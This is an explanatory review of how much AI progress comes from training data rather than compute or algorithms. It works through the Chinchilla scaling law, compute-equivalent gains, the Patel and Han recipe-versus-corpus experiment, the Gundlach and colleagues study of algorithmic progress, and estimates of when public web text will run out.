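# Data as a source of AI progress: new sources, filtering, and training data improved by machine learning

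## What does it mean to say that AI progress comes from data?

Training data is the text, images or other examples from which an AI model learns. Models have improved from year to year because developers have used more computing power for training, devised better training methods and assembled better data. Most accounts of AI progress measure the computing power and call everything else "algorithmic progress". Some researchers now argue that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data.

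### Training a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and computes its predictions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each token in a very large corpus from the tokens before it. After each batch of text, the training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it.

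The loss is the model's average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better, and a model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. In post-training, which comes afterwards, developers train the model further on worked examples, human preferences or tasks with rewards to shape how it uses what it has learned.

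Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The standard estimate for pretraining is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The model does about 2 operations per parameter to process each token, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compared this estimate with a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. The detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate.

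### The scaling law

A developer with a fixed budget therefore faces a choice, since a larger model leaves compute for fewer tokens. To find the best split, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens and fitted a formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's limited size, and it shrinks as N grows. B/D^β is the added loss from having seen a limited number of tokens. The constants A, B, α and β are chosen to fit the curve to the training runs and have no independent meaning.

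The original fit contained a mistake because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published figure and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Gopher, a model from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected values, the formula gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.13, or 0.18 in all. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.075, or just under 0.16 in all. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, more than seven points above Gopher.

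The corrected formula gives an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly changes with the compute budget because α and β are nearly equal, so compute almost cancels out of the expression for the ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers today often deliberately train small models on far more tokens than the optimum, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards.

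The general form of the scaling law deserves more trust than its fitted constants. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published imply about 70 tokens per parameter, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports a refit with E at 1.91 and β at 0.46. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that the approach is still widely used.

In the formula, D counts tokens regardless of their quality. A page of a physics textbook and a page of advertising spam add the same amount to it, so any difference between them has to show up in the fitted constants. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a corpus of web pages and a corpus of computer code, the best split between model size and tokens barely changed. But Besiroglu and colleagues cite later work in which higher-quality data lowered the best number of tokens per parameter, so the constants do seem to depend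 partly on data quality.

Loss is also a poor way to compare corpora. Repetitive boilerplate is easy to predict, so a model trained on it could reach a very low loss on similar text and still be useless for anything else. Researchers usually compare two corpora by training a model on each and giving both models the same test.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Test scores bring a difficulty of their own: five points on one test may be worth more than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed compute as a common currency. Their procedure was for improvements made after pretraining, but it works equally well for a new corpus:

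1. Train a model in the old way with compute C and record its score.
2. Train a model with the improvement, also with compute C, and record the higher score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to reach that higher score.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Suppose that a model trained on an old corpus needs 10^19 FLOP to reach a certain score, and that the same model recipe (architecture, optimizer, schedule and settings) needs 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP on a new corpus. The new corpus reduces the compute needed by a factor of 12. These figures match a real comparison of public corpora from 2019 and 2025 in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website.

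Such large compute multipliers can correspond to modest improvements in a model. If developers always split the budget well, the scaling law with the corrected constants implies that the part of the loss above E falls as compute to the power −0.18. Using twelve times as much compute then removes about a third of that part, and halving it takes nearly fifty times as much.

The multiplier also depends on the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimated that further training a large model on a carefully cleaned corpus of scientific text gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. They caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, since extra compute tends to help with everything.

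The gain from a better corpus or method can also depend on the amount of compute used. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, describes the simplest case as two parallel lines on a chart of capability against compute, with the line for the better corpus or method shifted left by a constant factor. If the lines are not parallel, the gain at 10^19 FLOP differs from the gain at 10^25 FLOP, so a small experiment can overstate or understate the gain at larger scale.

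### More data, better data, and algorithms that need less data

"Progress from data" can refer to three different changes. More data means a larger number of training tokens, D, drawn from the same kind of text. Better data means the same number of tokens with different content. An algorithm that needs less data changes the training recipe so that the model learns more from each token of the same corpus. To measure the value of better data, an experimenter has to change the corpus while holding compute and the recipe fixed. Changing the recipe on a fixed corpus measures the effect of the algorithm instead.

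In practice the categories overlap. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher came mostly from training on more text, but the decision to train that way reflected a discovery about method, and a breakdown of past gains that Epoch AI discusses lists "Chinchilla rebalancing" among the algorithmic innovations. A program that filters web pages is an algorithm, but it changes what the model is trained on, so the gain from it counts as data progress if that term means gains from changing the training material with recipe and compute held fixed. Model-written text is harder to classify. Some people class it as algorithmic because better algorithms produced it. Under the same definition it is data, although the accounting should then include the cost of producing it.

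### Why progress accounts hide data

Few laboratories disclose their training data, but outsiders can often estimate how much compute they used for training. Most accounts of AI progress therefore start with compute and give a name to whatever progress it doesn't explain.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses a formula, fitted to more than a hundred image-recognition models, in which accuracy depends on an "effective compute" budget and an "effective data" budget. Effective compute rises with the number of operations performed and with the calendar year. Effective data rises with the number of training images and with the year. The year terms capture improvements over time that the dataset doesn't record separately, and the paper interprets both terms as algorithmic progress. That progress includes better networks, but it would also include cleaner labels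 or a better choice of pictures.

In its summary, Epoch AI attributes about 45% of progress in image classification to compute, about 45% to algorithms, and about 10% to data. The 10% is an estimate of what more images contributed. The formula has no measure of image quality, so the estimate doesn't capture the effect of better images. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applied the same general approach to more than 200 language models.

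Epoch AI, whose researchers produced several of these estimates, now prefers the term "software progress" for reaching the same capability with less training compute through better algorithms or better data. It calls the older name "probably a bit of a misnomer".

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, made the case at greater length in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). He argues that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would be substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Nobody released such a model, and probably nobody trained one, so the gains from data are counted as gains from scale. He also compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). He considers their architectures and training set-ups practically identical, and he attributes Qwen3's much better performance to the large amount of mathematics, code and question-answering in its data.

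The comparison is suggestive but weak evidence. As Millidge says, Qwen3's corpus was both larger and better matched to the tests, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two changes. A model trained on material resembling the test may also have improved less in general than its score suggests. Millidge describes his evidence as "theoretically just vibes" and proposes an experiment that would settle the question by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with fixed compute, to see where the gains come from.

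### The argument and what would count against it

People who think data will keep driving AI progress expect improvements from three sources: text and recordings that earlier datasets left out, better filtering of the data developers already have, and models that choose or write training data.

New sources help if they contain knowledge or skills that the old corpus lacked. The claim that they drive AI progress would be doubtful if adding them at fixed compute did not improve performance on the tasks people care about, or if little untapped data remained.

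Filtering removes poor documents so that compute is used on good ones. It would be worrying if the gain faded as models grew, and there are two reasons to expect this. Small models have little capacity to waste, as *pretraining progress is mostly data* points out, whereas a large one may have room for many poor documents. Strict filtering also shrinks the corpus, so a long training run has to repeat the same text dozens of times. It would also be worrying if a filter helped only on the benchmark its designers had tuned it for.

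When a model selects or writes training data, the resulting gain counts as progress from data only if some of it remains after accounting for the compute used for that model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT had already been trained. This kind of imitation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but does not by itself produce a model better than the best one already trained. Showing that model-written data can do more than this requires cases in which the student outperforms the teacher.

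### The idea before 2020

The idea is older than large language models. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) took the title of *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* from an essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner on why mathematics describes nature so well. The three Google researchers argued that human language does not reduce to neat formulas, and that simple methods with enormous amounts of text do better than elegant theories. Their example was a corpus of a trillion words from unfiltered web pages, full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* closes with the advice to "follow the data" and to prefer unlabelled text because it is far more plentiful. The paper comes close to favouring more data over better data. It also argues from experience, and a response written within weeks, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Google* (2009), called it an "expert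 opinion piece".

The main example in computer vision is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her students built between 2007 and 2010. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," Li said in an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) describes how the team took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, gathered candidate pictures from the internet and had people check them. The team calculated that this would take about 19 years with undergraduates, so it hired 49,000 online workers in 167 countries instead. It had also considered using software to help with the labelling, but worried that machine-made datasets "can only match the best algorithms of the time", an early form of the objection to model-written data.

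The ImageNet dataset became the basis of an annual contest. In 2010, the best entry's five guesses missed the right label for 28% of images, and by the contest's end this had fallen to 3%. Most of that improvement must have come from better networks and faster hardware, because researchers were still training on the same million or so images years later. People often cite it as a triumph of data, and the contest would not have existed without the dataset. Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked* lists algorithm, hardware and data as joint requirements, none of which existed in its present form in 2007.

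The scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross made the boldest early statement that AI progress comes from data in 2016. In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, published by Edge, he examined how old the key algorithm and key dataset behind each of six celebrated advances were at the time.

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
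| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |

On average, the breakthroughs came about 18 years after the algorithm and under 3 years after the dataset, so Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets might have been the limiting factor. Six cases that he picked himself are weak evidence for this. He dates each algorithm from its first publication, although the winning system used a "variant" of it, so the comparison ignores decades of refinement. He dates each dataset from the version actually used, and Google gathered its translation data in the same year as the result, so a short lag is partly built in. The comparison also omits hardware, as well as datasets that led to no breakthrough.

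At about the same time, Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory was giving talks arguing that models were becoming commodities and that further gains would come from training data, an idea others later called "data-centric AI". The laboratory claims that on benchmarks after 2017, changes in how people fed data to models added about ten points of accuracy, while better models added a few tenths of a point. These are round numbers from what it calls a "biased retrospective", which does not list the benchmarks.

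In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained image networks on 300 million pictures, about 250 times as many as in the usual ImageNet training set, with roughly a fifth of the labels wrong. Performance on vision tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, and larger networks gained more than small ones. On ImageNet itself, accuracy rose only from 77.5% to 79.2%, and this gain came from more pictures rather than better ones. Compute also grew along with the data, because the network that started from the larger collection had gone through 36 million training steps before it saw ImageNet, compared with 5 million in total for the one trained from scratch.

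## How much of past progress came from data?

Millidge's evidence for the importance of data was indirect. Besides comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2, he pointed to Microsoft's Phi models, which do unusually well for their size and whose developers relied heavily on carefully chosen and model-written text. Epoch AI considers his argument the best it knows of for data being the main source of software progress. It adds that Surge AI, a company that sells human-made training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. That spending shows that developers expect data to improve their models, but it doesn't measure how much data has improved them.

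Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, made another indirect argument in *The sample efficiency black hole*. Openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can collect training data by querying a public model, but they can't copy its hyperparameters or training tricks that way. Patel argues that if the tricks accounted for most of the progress, catching up would be harder than it is. The argument is incomplete, because rivals can also learn tricks from published papers or rediscover them. Epoch AI also notes a counterargument that Chinese laboratories have not caught up with American ones through distillation (training on another model's outputs) alone.

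### Crossing recipes with corpora

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment of the kind Millidge had asked for. They chose open model recipes that represented the publicly known methods of each year from 2019 to 2025, and public corpora from the same years. They then trained combinations of the two at several compute budgets, up to 10^19 FLOP.

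The oldest recipe came from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and the newest from OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Between the two, researchers changed the optimizer, how the network represents word order, the scaling of signals between layers and the starting values of the parameters, among other things. The oldest corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was Ultra-FineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to select, from scrapes of the whole web, pages likely to improve a model.

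Patel and Han compared the models using OLMES, a combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They couldn't use loss because the models had learned from different kinds of text. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave 3.7.

The essay's headline comparison is that data gave 3.24 times as much as recipes, which is data's compute gain of 12.0 times divided by the recipes' 3.7 times. Logarithms are better for finding data's share of the total, because successive compute gains multiply. The natural logarithms of the gains are 2.48 for data and 1.31 for recipes, so data's share is 2.48 out of 3.79, or about two thirds. Spread evenly over six years, the gains are about 1.51 times a year for data and 1.24 times a year for recipes.

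### Whether the two gains multiply

If the gains were fully independent, changing both the recipe and the corpus would give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times. But Patel and Han put the joint gain at 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. At first this seems to conflict with their conclusion that the two effects are mostly independent. They base that conclusion on a grid of scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, where a linear model that gives every recipe and every corpus its own fixed number of points explains 88% of the variance.

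An additive model can explain most of the variance even when the joint gain is much smaller than the product of the separate gains. The table shows the natural logarithms of the gains, assuming Patel and Han measured both separate gains from the 2019 baseline.

| | 2019 corpus | 2025 corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 recipe | 0 | 2.48 |
| 2025 recipe | 1.31 | 2.71 |

If the gains were perfectly independent, the last cell would be 3.79. The actual value is 1.09 lower, so the joint gain is a third of what independence predicts. An additive model still explains about 94% of the variance in these four numbers, because most of that variance comes from the large difference between the corpora. An 88% fit is therefore weak evidence that the gains multiply.

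Because of the shortfall, data's share also depends on which change comes first. If the new corpus comes first, it provides a gain of 12.0 and the new recipe adds only a factor of 1.25, so data accounts for 92% of the joint gain on a log scale. If the new recipe comes first, it provides a gain of 3.7 and the new corpus adds a factor of about 4, so data's share is 52%. The average of the two orders is 72%. Data contributes more than the recipe in either order, but the experiment can't support a figure as exact as "two thirds".

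Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring. A gain of a fixed number of benchmark points corresponds to the same multiple of compute only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Noise also matters. Patel and Han ran multiple seeds (repeat runs with different random starting points) to get tighter bounds on their estimates, but some noise remained. The 12% that the additive model leaves unexplained could therefore be a real interaction between data and recipe or chance.

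*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) offers some separate support for independence. Its experiments compared a standard network with a modified one on FineWeb, a large web corpus, and on FineWeb-Edu, a version filtered for educational content. The modified network's loss fell faster as compute grew, and its advantage was nearly the same on both corpora. The fitted exponent rose from 0.1113 to 0.1168 on FineWeb and from 0.1095 to 0.1146 on FineWeb-Edu. Reaching GPT-3's benchmark scores with the modified network would take about 1.5 to 1.6 times as much compute on FineWeb as on FineWeb-Edu, although this estimate depends on extending the fitted curves beyond the measured range.

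### What Patel and Han's experiment leaves out

The training runs were very small. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Chinchilla's training used nearly 60,000 times as much compute.

The small scale could bias the result in either direction. A run of 5.8 billion tokens doesn't use up even OpenWebText, so the gain of 12.0 comes almost entirely from the content of the corpora rather than their size. In a run of a trillion tokens, a developer with only OpenWebText would have to repeat it more than a hundred times, so a larger corpus would help a great deal. But Patel and Han suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering.

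The experiment also used a narrow range of data. Most of the corpora are subsets of one web crawl, and none of the tests covered synthetic data. The experiment therefore measures how much better people became at selecting pages from the open web. Companies also train on licensed material, examples written by experts and text written by models, whose value the experiment did not measure.

The tests favour some kinds of data over others. A filter that keeps clear explanatory pages should help a small model answer easy multiple-choice questions, but might help less with writing software or following a long argument. Millidge would not see this as a flaw, since by "high quality" he means data that matches the tasks people care about. But the factor of 12.0 applies to OLMES, and other tests could give quite different numbers.

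Much research on architectures and training methods was meant to make larger runs possible, not to save compute at a fixed scale, and this is the most serious omission on the recipe side. Patel and Han explain that larger runs tend to break. The gradients, the signals used to adjust the parameters, can explode or vanish, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to be practical. Researchers developed better normalization and initialization to keep training stable, and FlashAttention to compute one of the network's main operations faster and with less memory. Such changes may make little difference in a comparison at 10^19 FLOP, but without them a developer might be unable to complete a run at 10^25 FLOP.

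### Algorithms whose gains grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain through algorithms alone the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for 2012 to 2023. They kept the training data fixed, using a sample of a web corpus called C4.

They began with ablations, in which an experimenter replaces one component of a model and measures how much extra compute the altered model needs. The model was a Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. The gains were small:

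| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer's computation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

These gains did not multiply either. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with older choices of normalization, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate estimates suggested that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed.

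The largest improvement was the Transformer. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and measured how the loss above E, the part a better model can remove, fell with compute. It fell faster for Transformers, in proportion to compute to the power −0.093, compared with −0.067 for LSTMs.

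The gain depends on compute because the exponents differ. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows roughly as compute to the power 0.28, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing LSTMs with early Transformers gives a gain of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023.

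Their other scale-dependent change was the move to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and tokens. An earlier OpenAI scaling law, by Kaplan and colleagues, had led developers to build models that were too large for their data, and this mistake did more harm as budgets grew. Correcting it gave a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 compute level. Everything else in the reconstruction contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold. On a log scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that total.

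These figures depend on extrapolating from experiments that used less than 10^18 FLOP to 10^22 FLOP, where small errors in the slopes produce enormous errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curve fixed at a point inside the range of their experiments, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the slope in a different way, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current one.

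The total does not include data. Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on datasets, and they considered the published estimates too uncertain to include. They cite a comparison in which most older web corpora were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while the makers of one new corpus claimed a tenfold gain. Their revised paper also cites Patel and Han as a sign that newer corpora such as Ultra-FineWeb could matter more.

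Dividing 22,000 by 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. The paper lists better data selection as one possible cause, along with better tokenizers, errors in the exponents and many small innovations that it did not study. Some readers of the first version, which had a smaller remainder, treated that remainder as data's contribution or as an upper limit on it. Alex Fogelson, a co-author, replied in an online discussion that "we don't claim that data must make up the remaining gap". The total is so sensitive to the exponents that different values could easily eliminate the factor of 6.5.

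### How the starting date changes data's share

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they start in different years. Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it excludes the switch to Transformers, the largest algorithmic change in Gundlach and colleagues' account. Since then, both studies find modest gains from recipes at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured a factor of 1.33 for their four components and allow another factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which divide the network into many parts and use only a few of them for each token. Patel and Han measured a factor of 3.7 for complete recipes.

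Moving the starting date back to 2017 would reduce data's share of progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers produced a 20- to 50-fold gain at around 10^19 FLOP. Multiplying that by Patel and Han's 3.7 gives 74 to 185 for algorithms, against 12.0 for data, and data's share on a log scale falls from two thirds to about one third. This calculation is crude because it mixes gains measured by loss with gains measured by benchmarks and leaves out any data progress before 2019. Still, it shows that a claim about data's share of progress needs to specify a starting date.

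Data's share could also be smaller at larger compute budgets. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a factor of 2 is too low for mixture-of-experts models. It cites one paper that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain grows with compute. The two estimates disagree, but if either is roughly right, small experiments miss much of what recipes contribute to frontier models. The gain from data could change with scale too, and neither Patel and Han's experiment nor Gundlach and colleagues' can show by how much.

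Because gains can depend on scale, the measured rate of yearly progress also depends on the baseline and on how fast compute grows. Suppose a developer adopts mixture-of-experts Transformers once and afterwards only increases its compute budget each year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. They would show no improvement after the first year relative to ordinary Transformers, if the gain over those is assumed to be a constant twofold. Using the first version's figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 along the actual path of compute growth with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP.

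This distorts an estimate more when the estimate covers a longer period. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so an old discovery is unlikely to be counted as new progress. This error is more likely in studies that cover a decade.

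### Why loss and benchmarks can disagree

Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, while Patel and Han measured benchmark scores. Better data can have very different effects on these two measures.

Whether a change in training data looks like progress can depend on the measure. Loss counts every token in the test text, including names, formatting and stock phrases, while a benchmark counts only whether the model gets the answers right. If a developer replaces a large part of an ordinary web corpus with worked mathematics, the model may do much better on a mathematics test even though its loss on ordinary web text gets slightly worse.

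The figure of 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain is also based on loss, so it may include little of the benefit of better data. Even if algorithms accounted for the whole figure, data could still be responsible for much of the improvement on benchmarks.

A lower loss does not always mean a higher benchmark score, even when the data stays the same. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes pretraining runs for a model of about a billion parameters with different learning rates and batch sizes. All the final losses were within 1% of the lowest, but the run with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score. Benchmark scores are also noisier than loss. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, compute multipliers calculated from accuracy fluctuated more than those calculated from loss. Patel and Han had to use benchmarks despite the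 noise because they were comparing corpora.

OpenAI has published loss figures, which it calls log-perplexity, for much larger models. It tested 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, before post-training, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a newsletter post about the figures, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss although they came almost three years apart. It concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, so pretraining loss would not have shown most of it.

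Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The test set is small and comes from a single company's codebase, and the newsletter post mentions concerns that a change of tokenizer or another measurement artefact affected the curve. The figures also don't show whether the faster decline came from more compute, better algorithms or better data.

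### Estimates from released models

Most estimates of the overall rate of software progress come from models that companies have released. Researchers record each model's release date, estimated training compute and some measure of its capability, then work out how quickly the compute needed for a given capability has fallen.

One way to do this is to pick a capability level and plot the compute of the models that reached it over time. With few models, this can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. A fivefold gain each month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. Other researchers fit a statistical model to all the data at once, which makes the estimate less sensitive to any single comparison but requires assumptions about how capability depends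 on compute and time.

Epoch AI's 2026 review collects the main results, including those from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues) and three 2025 studies (Ho and colleagues; Scher; Whitfill, Snodin and Becker).

| Study | Estimated gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 |
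| Ho and colleagues, 2025, alternative regression | 20 | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |

The ranges are 95% intervals, except for Scher's, which is an 80% interval. The first row covers only pretraining, and the others include some post-training gains. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though it says this guess might change from one day to the next.

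Even these wide ranges may be too narrow, because they were calculated as if the statistical model were correct. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption is false and could bias the study's estimate in either direction. According to Epoch AI, the true rate could be as low as one-ninth of that estimate.

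None of these studies reliably separates better data from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues tried to split progress into parameter efficiency and data efficiency, and attributed most of it to data efficiency. But data efficiency there means reaching the same result with fewer tokens, which could come from a better algorithm or from better text. Small changes to the fitting procedure also sometimes reversed the split.

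A single well-documented case avoids some of these problems. nanochat, a small open training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, produces a model for about $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, tentatively divides this 600-fold fall in cost into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimizing code for particular hardware and 8 from better data. The 5 and the 8 are close to what Patel and Han measured seven months later. But the essay's two figures are guesses, chosen so that the four factors multiply to 600, and its author has no experience of training language models.

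Patel and Han's gains are also much smaller than the observational estimates. A threefold gain each year compounds to 729-fold over six years, while they found a joint gain of about 15-fold, or 44-fold if the separate gains are multiplied. This may be because recipes and data both brought larger gains at the scale of commercial models, or because companies gained a great deal from private and synthetic data that the experiment did not include. The observational estimates may also be too high. The figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the 2024 study's interval starts at 1.5 times a year, just below Patel and Han's 1.57.

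Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent algorithms both played an important part, but is not convinced that either fully explains the numbers. It observes that models improved considerably in the year before its review, although training compute grew little. This favours data as the explanation for that period, because algorithms whose gains depend on growing compute can't easily account for the improvement.

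## Where can new recorded data come from?

If data has driven much of AI's past progress, the amount of useful data left is one limit on future progress. Language models have learned mostly from human-written text on the public web, and the supply of that text is finite. Other possible sources include documents that earlier scrapes skipped, private archives, and sound, video and sensor readings.

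### How much public text exists

The best-known estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they revised in 2024. They started with Google's search index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. From Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped pages, they worked out that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text. A token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index should hold roughly

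250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Their published median is 510 trillion tokens, because they used probability distributions instead of single values. The 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, mostly because nobody outside Google knows how large its index is. As a check, they added up estimates of how much text internet users upload each year. The total, 3,100 trillion tokens, serves as an upper limit because it includes pages that search engines can't reach.

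Much of this text is junk or repeats other pages. Villalobos and colleagues judged from earlier filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text after removing duplicates. They then raised their estimate because a model can learn something from reading the same text several times. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, puts the adjusted stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Without counting repeats, the amount of usable text is smaller, at about 50 to 200 trillion tokens (10% to 40% of 510 trillion).

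New writing adds to the stock slowly. Villalobos and colleagues assumed growth of 0% to 10% a year, after finding that Google's index had hardly grown in a decade. They left out text written by models, which is now harder to separate from human writing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by the company Graphite that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. If that is right, a new crawl of the web contains much less new human writing than its size suggests.

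### When it might run out

To date the shortage, Villalobos and colleagues also had to forecast demand. They used two methods and gave them equal weight. One extended the historical trend, in which the training sets of language models grew about 2.4 times a year. The other started from forecasts of training compute. With C = 6ND and 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens in a compute-optimal run is

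D = √(20C/6).

A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would therefore use about 400 trillion tokens, close to the whole adjusted stock they projected. Their median estimate for when training would reach that point was 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. If developers train models on more than the optimal number of tokens, as many do, it would happen about a year earlier.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, suggests that general-purpose public text could plausibly run out before 2027, but that developers are unlikely to run out of data for large training runs by 2030 because they can also use other media and model-written text. Stanford HAI still gives the 2026 to 2032 range for text running out, and reports that some leading researchers think the high-quality text has already run out.

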